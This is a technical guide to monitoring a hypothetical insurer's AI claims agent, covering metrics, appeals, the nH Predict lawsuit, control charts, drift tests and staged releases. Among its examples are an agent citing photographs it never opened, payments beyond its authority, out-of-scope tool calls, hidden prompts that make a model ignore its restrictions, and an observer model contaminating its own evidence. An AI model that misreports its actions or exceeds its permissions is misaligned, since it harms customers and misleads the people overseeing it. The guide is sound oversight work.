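The hypothetical insurer's service agent has 6,000 conversations a month, and 4,500 of them end without a person getting involved, a containment rate of 75%. In 450 of those, the customer leaves before the agent answers. After another 900, the customer comes back about the same matter within a week. The remaining 3,150 conversations, or 52.5% of the total, may have solved the problem. This figure is probably too high, because a customer who is wrongly told that her policy excludes a leak may believe it and never return. But some of the 450 who leave early may have found the answer themselves.

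The insurer could raise containment to 85% by hiding the button for reaching an employee, even if the agent answered no more questions correctly. It should therefore separately count customers who asked for a person and did not get one. Reviewers can also read a random sample of contained conversations and check what happened afterwards. For example, if a customer wanted to add her spouse to the policy, they can check in the policy system whether the agent did it.

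### Who answers a survey and what they are rating

Suppose 90% of the 7,200 customers whom the claims agent pays each month are satisfied, and 20% of the 800 whom it denies. The true satisfaction rate is 83%. The insurer surveys everyone, and 30% of the paid customers answer. The result then depends on how many denied customers answer:

| Share of denied customers who answer | Answers from paid customers | Answers from denied customers | Satisfaction score |
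|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,160 | 80 | 87.5% |
| 60% | 2,160 | 480 | 77.3% |

The service is the same in both rows. The insurer can correct for the difference between them by scoring paid and denied customers separately, then weighting each score by the actual number of customers in that group. This gives 83% in both cases.

Weighting does not help if the customers who answer differ from others with the same outcome. If 80 of 800 denied customers answer and 16 of those 80 are satisfied, the true share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 2% to 92%, depending on the 720 who did not answer. The insurer can narrow this range by phoning a random sample of those 720. It should also check what triggers the survey. If the software sends it only when the agent marks a conversation as resolved, customers who gave up will never receive it.

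Even if every customer answered, a satisfaction survey would mostly measure whether they got the money. The customer with the burst hose received $400 too much and has good reason to be pleased, while another customer may be furious about a correct denial. An insurer that trains its agent to raise satisfaction may therefore teach it to overpay.

An insurer can test whether satisfaction scores are related to accuracy by surveying the customers whose denials are in the monthly review sample. If correctly and wrongly denied customers are equally unhappy, the score cannot help the insurer find wrong denials. With only 16 wrong denials in a month's sample of 200, the insurer would need several months of answers to compare the two groups. Surveys can still show whether customers understood the decision and knew how to dispute it, which are better questions to ask denied customers than how satisfied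 they are.

### Comparing the agent with human handlers

Suppose human handlers pay 1,200 of the 2,000 claims that the agent escalates and deny 800. Assume for simplicity that every customer answers the survey:

| Outcome | Satisfied with the agent | Satisfied with human handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 90% of 7,200 | 92% of 1,200 |
| Denied | 20% of 800 | 35% of 800 |
| All | 83% of 8,000 | 69% of 2,000 |

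The agent scores worse than the handlers on both paid and unpaid claims, but its overall score is higher because it pays nine claims in ten, while the handlers pay six in ten. If the handlers had the agent's mix of outcomes, they would score 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 35% = 86%.

Claim size and channel also affect satisfaction. A customer who loses $250 of food may be happy with a two-line message, while one with a ruined kitchen may want to talk to somebody. People who phone may already have failed to get an answer in the app. The insurer should therefore compare claims of similar size made through the same channel, although these groups quickly become too small to support firm conclusions. Adjusting for outcome also hides the agent's own effect on satisfaction if it denies claims that a person would have paid.

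A random trial avoids most of these problems. Just before the agent decides a claim alone, the software could give the claim a one-in-20 chance of going to a human handler instead. Handlers would then get about 400 claims a month that differ from the agent's only by chance. Only about 40 of those would be denials, so the trial would have to run for several months to show how denied customers in each group feel.

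A published satisfaction score for an automated claims service needs the same scrutiny. Readers can learn little from it unless they know how many customers answered, the response rate, what share of those who answered had their claims denied, and who paid for the survey.

### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The hypothetical insurer reverses 20 of the 40 denials that customers appeal in a month, while its random review put the number of wrong denials at about 64 out of 800. If each reversal marks an error and each denial that survives an appeal was correct, the month looks like this:

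| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not appealed | 44 | 716 | 760 |
| Total | 64 | 736 | 800 |

Wrongly denied customers are far more likely to appeal (31%) than correctly denied ones (3%), so appeals are a good place to look for errors. But an estimated 44 wrongly denied customers have not appealed and are still owed money. Because of the review's sampling error, the true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 30 to 100, which means appeals correct between a fifth and two-thirds of them.

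The assumption about reversals is also doubtful. An insurer may reverse a denial because the customer sent a second plumber's report, or because arguing over $300 costs more than paying it. If 5 of the 20 reversals were made for such reasons, appeals revealed only 15 of the 64 errors. An upheld denial may also be wrong, especially if the person hearing the appeal relies on the agent's summary. The insurer should record why it reversed each decision, with separate codes for agent error, new evidence and goodwill.

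A falling reversal rate can be good news. Suppose an insurer receives 40 appeals in a month and reverses 20 of the denials. It then adds an appeal button to its denial letters, and the next month it receives 100 appeals and reverses 35. The reversal rate drops from 50% to 35%, but 15 more customers get a denial overturned.

### How few patients appeal

Public data on appeals is much better for US health insurance than for household insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the government website for people who buy their own health insurance. In 2024, insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%. KFF says that insurers upheld 66% of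 the appealed denials, but the counts it printed give 63%, possibly because the government withholds some small numbers. At either rate, insurers reversed about 0.1% of all denials on appeal.

Many of the other denials were probably not worth appealing. A quarter of the reasons insurers reported were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were about medical necessity. A denied claim also still counts as a denial if the doctor files a new claim and gets paid. But many patients don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

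Patients appeal more often when they are still waiting for treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance for older people. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. For HealthCare.gov plans in 2025, insurers overturned an average of 43% of appealed prior authorization denials, according to *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026), a summary of another KFF analysis.

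Denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients go for rehabilitation after hospital, have the highest reversal rate. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for these admissions in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and 95% of those appeals succeeded.

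| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical insurer, one month | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% to 37% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The inspector general concluded that the 95% rate shows some patients were at first denied necessary care, as quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. This seems right, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than "some". If every reversal marks an error, at least 17% of the denials were wrong, but we can't tell from the data how many of the 82% that nobody appealed were also wrong. Insurers' representatives objected to the report, according to Connole's *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but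 Expert Wants Transparency* (2026).

### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth depends partly on what a reversal rate can prove. The case concerns nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses when managing patients' care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, include the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022.

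The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end cover for care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the main claims. The software compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for one patient, Lokken, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. It also alleges that the company knew the algorithm had "a 90% error rate", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

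The complaint's numbers do not support that phrase. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. If those 180 were errors, the error rate for all denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The inspector general's data do not settle the question either. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials, but those were denials of requests for admission to a nursing facility. The lawsuit is about patients whose coverage was cut off.

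UnitedHealth denies that the software decides claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan for future care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it, and that every case that could end in a denial is reviewed by a physician from a group of about 122. As described, the system supports or augments decisions, in the NAIC's terms. Whether it worked that way depends on how freely the physicians departed from the software's estimate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

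No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs pursue two claims based on their contracts. Their plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that UnitedHealth broke this promise by using software.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code or data. The order left open whether the software makes coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate report, according to which UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it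 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether the extra denials were wrong.

The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its AI Review Board's documents on the oversight of nH Predict. An insurer should therefore expect that its monitoring records may be used as evidence for or against it.

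The case has since moved towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid too much for plans that did not provide the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts should not second-guess premiums filed with regulators. The court allowed it to amend its answer on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies all liability and points out that the court has not certified a class.

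In May, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class certification and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027 in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. Those dates may change because the September ruling postponed the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and required both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

### Connecting a complaint to the decision

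A complaint helps an insurer fix its agent only if someone can trace it to the decision that caused it. This is usually hard because customers complain in chats, phone calls, letters to regulators and survey comments, often without giving a claim number or using the word "complaint".

Suppose a customer writes, "Nobody even looked at my photos, and my son's asthma is getting worse." The hypothetical insurer turns this into a complaint record:

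| Field | Who fills it in | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's words | Copied unchanged | The full message |
| Decision concerned | A program, or a person if there is more than one match | Claim number, decision record, trace identifier |
| Subject | Complaints handler | Evidence ignored |
| Urgency | Complaints handler | Risk to a child's health; phone today |
| Finding | Claims reviewer | The agent never opened the photographs, though its letter cites them: invented tool call |

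The program can find the claim from the customer's policy number and the date of the message. If the customer has two open claims, a person should choose between them, because a wrong match sends the reviewer to the wrong trace. A complaint about something the service agent said should be linked to the trace of that conversation, since there may be no claim.

The complaint form needs separate fields for the subject and the finding. The customer knows that her photographs seem to have made no difference, but only the trace can show whether the agent opened them. If the complaints handler enters "photographs not opened" as a fact, the insurer's error counts will include customers' guesses. The form should also allow more than one subject per complaint. The handler should use "other" sparingly. It is the least useful category in KFF's data on reasons for denial, and also the largest, at 36%.

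A language model can search all 6,000 service conversations for complaints. If 120 contain one, and the model finds 85% of these and wrongly marks 1% of the rest, it will mark about 161 conversations, of which 102 are real complaints, and miss 18. A random sample of 300 unmarked conversations would probably contain only one of the missed complaints, so reviewers should also check conversations where complaints are more likely, such as those in which the customer asked to speak to a person.

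Once complaints are linked to decisions, the insurer can count them by policy clause and prompt version. Suppose customers complain about 30 of a month's 800 denials, including 9 of the 40 that the agent made under clause 4.2 with a new prompt. The complaint rate for those 40 is 23%, compared with 3% for all other denials. The clause may be unpopular, or the new prompt may be causing the agent to misread it. Reviewers can find out by reading all 40 decisions, including the 31 that drew no complaint.

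## Setting alert thresholds for changes in the agent's behaviour

A customer may complain about a wrong denial two months after the agent made it, and by then the agent has denied about 1,600 more claims. To find a fault sooner, the insurer needs alerts on measures available within minutes or days, even though they are weaker evidence of whether the decisions are right.

### Fast and slow signals

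| Available within | Signal | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Failed tool calls, slow replies | The agent is working without some of its evidence | A broken tool can return an empty reply without an error |
| Days | Denial, payment and escalation rates | The agent is reading a clause or rule differently | A storm can change the claims while the agent stays the same |
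| Weeks | Error rate in reviewed files | The agent is making more mistakes | A month's sample is too small to show a modest change |
| Months | Appeals and complaints | Customers have suffered harm | Most wrongly denied customers may say nothing |

The reviewed error rate matters most to the insurer, but an alert based on it can easily miss a large increase. The hypothetical insurer estimated the rate at 2.6% from its monthly sample, with a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. An alert set three standard errors above that would trigger at 5.3%. If the true rate doubled to 5.2%, a month's sample would have slightly less than an even chance of triggering the alert.

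Fast signals can stand in for the error rate that reviewers measure. Suppose the document tool begins to time out on one call in twenty, and the agent decides those claims without a plumber's report. Reviewers might not find the wrong denials until next month, while a count of failed calls shows the problem within the hour. The insurer is assuming that fast signals track errors, so after every fault it should check which signals moved and when. A fall in escalations, for instance, could mean that the agent has become more efficient or that it no longer detects when customers mention injuries.

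Tools that fail without returning an error need a separate check. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared each tool result with the forms the tool can return. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey corrupted the agent's material, nearly always within one step. It would probably catch a weather service that returns nothing, but not one that returns yesterday's weather for the wrong suburb.

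### A control chart for the denial rate

A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits, which the insurer sets so that chance alone rarely takes a point outside them. The simplest kind is the Shewhart chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart. The hypothetical insurer plots one point for every 400 autonomous decisions, which makes 20 points a month, or about one per working day. The agent normally denies 10% of claims, so:

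standard deviation = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 1.5%

limits = 10% ± 3 × 1.5% = 5.5% and 14.5%

An alert goes off if the agent denies more than 58 or fewer than 22 of the 400 claims. If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, this happens by chance about once in 370 daily counts, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's help page. A jump in the denial rate from 10% to 14%, as in the earlier example of 320 extra denials, would set off the alert after about three working days on average.

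A small, lasting rise takes much longer to detect. If the denial rate goes up to 11.5%, the agent denies six more customers a day, but most days stay well inside the limits. This is a shift of one standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an average delay of 43.89 points for a shift of that size. That is about 44 working days, during which the agent would make about 260 extra denials. The textbook figure assumes measurements that follow a bell curve with a constant spread. The spread of a denial count grows a little as the rate rises, and a direct calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 35 working days, or seven weeks.

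### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart reacts sooner because it carries each day's deviation forward. The insurer first expresses the day's rate in standard deviations from normal:

y = (today's denial rate − 10%) / 1.5%

It then updates a running sum, which can never fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

An alert goes off when the sum exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the insurer wants to detect, so for a shift of one standard deviation k is 0.5. A common choice for h is 5. A second sum, with −y in place of y, detects falls. Here is how the chart might look after the rate has risen:

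| Day | Denials in 400 | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 43 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 55 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 46 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 49 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alert) |

The sum passes 5 on day 9, although no single day exceeds the upper limit of 58 denials. Day 7 comes within three of that limit. The chart also gives an estimate of the new rate. The textbook's formula takes the normal rate and adds k standard deviations, then adds the sum, also in standard deviations, divided by the number of days it has been above zero: 10% + 0.5 × 1.5% + 1.5% × 5.5 / 9 = 11.7%.

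The textbook's average delays, translated into the insurer's denial rates, are:

| True denial rate | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Cumulative sum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 370 points | 465 | 430 |
| 10.75% | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 11.5% | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 13% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 14.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

For the rise to 11.5%, the cumulative sum cuts the delay from 44 working days to about 10 and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects very large changes slightly faster than the ordinary cumulative sum, so people often run both, according to the textbook. With a head start, the sum begins at 2.5 instead of zero, which suits the days after a repair or an update, when the insurer has more reason to expect trouble. According to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, the international standard for cumulative-sum charts covers counted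 data, such as denials, as well as measurements.

All these delays hold only if the insurer knows the normal denial rate. If it estimates the rate from one month of 8,000 decisions, the estimate could easily be a third of a percentage point too low. The cumulative sum would then give a false alarm about every 170 points instead of every 465. A few months of data make a safer baseline, as long as reviewers found the agent's work acceptable in those months. Otherwise the insurer would be using a faulty agent's denial rate as the normal one.

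### When the claims change instead of the agent

On a normal day, the 400 decisions include 100 slow leaks, of which the agent denies 25%, and 300 other claims, of which it denies 5%, for a total of 40 denials, or 10%. If a storm brings 400 extra claims a day and the agent denies 5% of those, it makes 60 denials in 800 decisions, or 7.5%. A chart that allows for the larger number of claims would still raise an alert within three days, even though the agent treats every type of claim as before.

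The storm can also hide a fault. Suppose that during the same week, a prompt change makes the agent deny 45% of slow leaks. It now denies 80 of 800 claims, or 10%, so the chart shows a normal rate even though 20 more customers a day get a denial.

The insurer can avoid both problems by comparing the actual number of denials with the number it would expect from that day's claims:

expected denials = 100 × 25% + 700 × 5% = 60

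standard deviation = √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 700 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 7.2

The 80 actual denials are 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 60, and a cumulative sum of the differences between actual and expected denials raises an alert on the third day. As with comparisons between groups of customers, the insurer should sort claims by facts that the agent did not determine.

Alert thresholds should also account for seasons. More pipes freeze in January, so January's claims should be compared with those from past Januaries. But the agent may have worked through only one January or none, and human handlers made the decisions before that.

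Even after these adjustments, daily rates usually vary more than the formula predicts, because claims arrive in clusters. If the real standard deviation is 2.5 points instead of 1.5, the rate will fall outside 5.5% to 14.5% by chance on about one day in 14. The insurer should base its limits on the variation it has recorded, excluding variation it can explain.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. But a baseline that moves with the data can miss slow changes. If the denial rate rises by 0.1 points a week, a chart that compares each day with the previous four weeks will show a difference of only about 0.25 points, even though the rate rises by more than 5 points in a year. The insurer can use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to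 detect slow ones. When it has good reason to move the fixed baseline, it should record the reason.

### Testing inputs and outputs for drift

The denial rate can change because the claims changed or because the agent did. Drift tests help separate these causes by comparing the distribution of a variable in recent weeks with its distribution in a reference period. The variable can be an input, such as the type of claim, the amount claimed or the length of the documents, or an output, such as the clause the agent cites, the number of tool calls or the share of the claimed amount it pays.

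Insurers and banks often use the population stability index, which adds up one term for each category:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

During the storm, slow leaks fall from 25% of decisions to 12.5%, and other claims rise from 75% to 87.5%. The index is 0.087 + 0.019 = 0.11. By convention, values below 0.1 count as small and values above 0.25 as large, but these cut-offs are not specifically tied to wrong decisions. The share of claims involving a rare clause could double with little change in the index.

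Significance tests have the opposite problem. If slow leaks go from 25% of 8,000 decisions one month to 27% the next, a standard test gives a difference of 2.9 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, but the index is only 0.002. The mix has probably changed, but hardly enough to matter. If an insurer sends an alert for every statistically significant change in its inputs, its staff will soon ignore the alerts.

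The insurer can save 200 past claims as a fixed test set and have the agent decide them again every night, with the payment and letter tools switched off. Since the claims are the same, any change in the decisions beyond ordinary variation comes from the agent, the model or the tools. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's guide to running reliable services, recommends such artificial traffic for services with few users. It also warns that artificial requests can succeed while real ones fail. This could happen here if new documents arrive in a format that the saved claims do not contain.

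Such tests may also reveal some changes that a supplier makes to the model without changing its name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried to detect such changes from a model's answers alone. The paper reports that its tests reliably detected hidden prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. None of its methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of two models, Gemma and Mistral, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The 200 saved claims can help to show whether a change that small matters for claims handling.

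### Fifty charts and three false alarms

An insurer that charts several measures for each state, clause and type of claim can easily have 50 charts. With limits of three standard deviations, each point has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm. If the charts are independent, that gives:

50 charts × 20 days × 0.0027 = 2.7 false alarms a month

The chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Wider limits would reduce the number but delay alerts about real changes. With limits of four standard deviations, the 50 charts would produce a false alarm about once in 16 months, but a Shewhart chart would take about 740 working days to show the rise from 10% to 11.5%. Cumulative sums can reduce false alarms with much less added delay. Raising the limit h from 5 to 8 cuts their false alarms from about two a month to one in ten months, and increases the delay for the same rise only from 10 days to about 16.

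Charts often move together, so one change can trigger several alerts. The payment rate is 100% minus the denial rate, so an insurer that charts both will get every alert twice. A fault in the weather service could shift the denial rate, the reasons in the letters and the number of repeat contacts on the same morning. The monitoring software should group alerts that begin together and share a tool, a clause or an agent version, so that staff investigate them as one problem.

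Alerts on small groups need a minimum number of decisions. For a clause with ten decisions a day and a 10% denial rate, four denials cross the upper limit, and four or more occur by chance about once in 78 days. The lower limit is below zero, so a fall in the denial rate can never trigger an alert. The insurer can wait until such a clause has enough decisions to plot a useful point, or combine it with others. Google suggests combining small services that are likely to fail together, but warns that a complete failure of one of them may then go unnoticed. Clauses that depend on the same document search would be a reasonable group.

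### Error budgets for deadlines

Another kind of alert, which Google's engineers use for online services, works well for deadlines. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the allowed failure rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

For a claims deadline, the insurer should not wait for the legal limit. If the agent stops acknowledging claims today, the first breach of a 15-day deadline is 15 days away. The hypothetical insurer therefore sets an internal target of acknowledging 99% of claims within an hour. With 10,000 claims in 30 days, its budget is 100 late acknowledgements. Google suggests these starting points:

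| Window | Burn rate | Late acknowledgements | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 14.4% | 2% | Immediate |
| 6 hours | 6 | 6% | 5% | Immediate |
| 3 days | 1 | 1% | 10% | Next working day |

Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720 = 2% of the budget. At that rate, the whole budget would be gone in about two days.

The one-hour rule does not suit this insurer, which receives only about 14 claims an hour, so two late acknowledgements would trigger the alert. Even if the agent met its target exactly, this would happen in about six hours of every month. Over a six-hour period, five of about 83 claims would have to be acknowledged late to trigger the alert, which would rarely happen by chance.

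A low target can also make the alert useless. If the insurer required only 90% of acknowledgements to be sent within an hour, 10% could be late, and an alert set at 14.4 times that rate would go off only if 144% were late, which is impossible. Google points out that even a total failure would use just 1.4% of such an error budget in an hour.

Google adds a second window, about a twelfth as long as the first, and raises the alert only while both are above the threshold, so that alerts don't outlast the problem. It also advises suppressing duplicate alerts, because one severe failure can cross all three thresholds at once.

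Wrongful denials should not have a budget like this, because the method treats failures as interchangeable and, up to a point, acceptable. That makes sense for a web page that a customer can reload, but not for a household left without a kitchen because its claim was wrongly denied. If the insurer allowed 2% of its 800 monthly denials to be wrong, a month with 10 wrong denials would appear to leave room for six more, and a manager might use that room to try a riskier prompt. The insurer owes each of those 10 customers a correction, whatever the total is.

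Any agent will make some wrong denials, and any threshold on the error rate will let some of them pass without an alert. The threshold should determine only how urgently somebody looks for a common cause. Google says that it may make sense to investigate every failure when individual requests are valuable and users cannot retry them.

### Events that call for an alert the first time

One forbidden payment among 7,200 is a rate of 0.01%, which no chart of rates would show. Some events therefore need an alert on a single occurrence:

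| Event | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Payment above the agent's authority | The total of all payments on the claim, including any that the agent split |
| Tool call outside the agent's scope, such as a change to a customer's bank details | Each call against a list of permitted tools and the claim in hand |
| Payment without a decision record | Every payment against the store of records |
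| Second payment for the same loss | Invoice numbers and amounts already paid |
| Denial that the law reserves for a licensed professional | The decision-maker named in the record |

The insurer's tools should block most of these events, so an alert usually means that a control has failed as well as the agent. Even a payment only $20 over the limit matters, because the same gap could let through $20,000. Blocked attempts are less urgent and belong in a daily count with its own threshold.

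These alerts work only if a program can recognise the event without judgement. For example, a program can check the trace to see whether the agent cited photographs it never opened, but "the agent ignored evidence" is too vague to check.

Dubey compared fixed checks of this kind with a statistical monitor that learned what healthy runs look like, using the same runs for both. One fixed check recalculated the agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Together with a check that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96%. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

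The comparison favours fixed checks for work that ends in a number, but Dubey had inserted most of the failures, and the main agents used small models. A later test with 64 healthy runs also gave no false alarm. Even with 127 clean runs, the false alarm rate could still be about 2%, or some 190 false alarms a month for an agent that makes 8,000 decisions a month. The insurer should run any new rule silently on past claims before letting it interrupt anyone.

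### Trial runs and staged release

Many changes in the agent's behaviour begin with a new prompt or model, so the insurer knows when to look for them. It can start with a trial in which the new version decides the same claims as the current one but cannot issue payments or denials or write to anyone.

Suppose both versions decide the same week's 2,000 claims and disagree on 60. The new version denies 45 that the current one pays and pays 15 that the current one denies. Its denial rate is therefore 1.5 points higher, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven far less than once in a thousand times. If the insurer had instead switched versions and compared one week with the next, the same difference would have been much weaker evidence, because the change in claims alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The trial also identifies the 60 files to review,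 and reviewers can check them without knowing which version made which decision.

An agent can decide the same claim differently on different runs, so the current version should decide the claims twice to show how many differences are normal. Comparing the new version with the current one will not reveal errors that both make. It will also miss problems in conversation, because no customer will answer if the new version asks for another photograph.

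A staged release therefore comes next, in which the new version decides a small random share of live claims. At 1%, it would make four decisions a day, enough to reveal crashes and forbidden actions but too few to compare rates. At 10%, it would make 800 decisions in a month, and the difference in denial rates would have a margin of about 2.2 points either way. At 50%, the margin would be 1.3 points. The early stages therefore mainly limit the damage, and the insurer learns about small changes only near the end. Because claims are assigned at random, a storm affects both versions equally. The insurer should keep each claim with one version until it closes, decide in advance what would stop the release, and keep the old version ready to restore.

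Alert thresholds need to be reset when the agent's model changes. When Dubey calibrated the statistical monitor on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and could barely tell good runs from bad. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model. An insurer that changes models without resetting its thresholds may get many false alarms in the week after the change, when it most needs to notice real problems.

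Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to its coding agent's prompt in April 2026, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The company now promises to run broad tests on every prompt change to the product, and to use gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that could make the model less capable. An instruction to write shorter letters could do similar damage in claims, perhaps by leading the agent to leave out the reason for a denial. The insurer would need a test for that fault to find it before customers did.

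### Detecting degradation in live systems

Public accounts from live systems suggest that people often notice a decline before monitoring detects it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of its models' answers. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, but the share rose after an unrelated change to how the company distributed traffic, reaching 16% in the worst hour. The company's benchmarks did not capture the problems users were reporting, and releasing changes to small groups first did not prevent them. Anthropic partly blamed noisy evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

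Suppose a supplier's fault like this made the hypothetical insurer's agent deny every claim it affected. If it affected 0.8% of decisions, the denial rate would rise from 10% to about 10.7%. The cumulative-sum chart would take around 38 working days to raise an alert, and the Shewhart chart about 155. If the fault affected 16% of decisions, either chart would raise an alert at once.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 faults in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The faults lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed, and in about 70% of cases the assistant's user found them by reading its output. In one case, an error page from a failed web request got into the material the language model was summarising, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A fault can therefore produce fluent text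 that sets off no technical alarm. Wu included only faults that automated checks had missed, so the figures don't measure how often those checks fail. Wu also classified the faults together with an AI system that had helped to build the assistant. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, also reports that outside measures stayed normal while agents got worse, although Liu judged this with a score his own company designed.

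An agent that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong, so an insurer should not use consistency as a quick signal of accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models in 100-turn conversations where they had to keep track of things like budgets and warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, because the model had settled on a wrong state of affairs and kept reasoning from it. None of the measures gave a reliable early warning across models, even with cumulative sums and other standard detectors. These were small or older models, and stronger ones may keep track for longer.

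Şenol also calculated the smallest fall from 80% accuracy that a simple threshold could detect using windows of 20 turns. It was 24 percentage points for one conversation and 5 points for 18 conversations pooled together. Repeating the check at each of 67 turns raises the figure for one conversation to 38 points, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. For claims that stay open for weeks, the insurer will learn more by pooling many of them than by monitoring each one separately.

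A language model can read the agent's output in place of a person, but the model needs supervision too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, built such an observer and recorded ten silent failures by the observer during development. In one, the observer contaminated its own evidence file.

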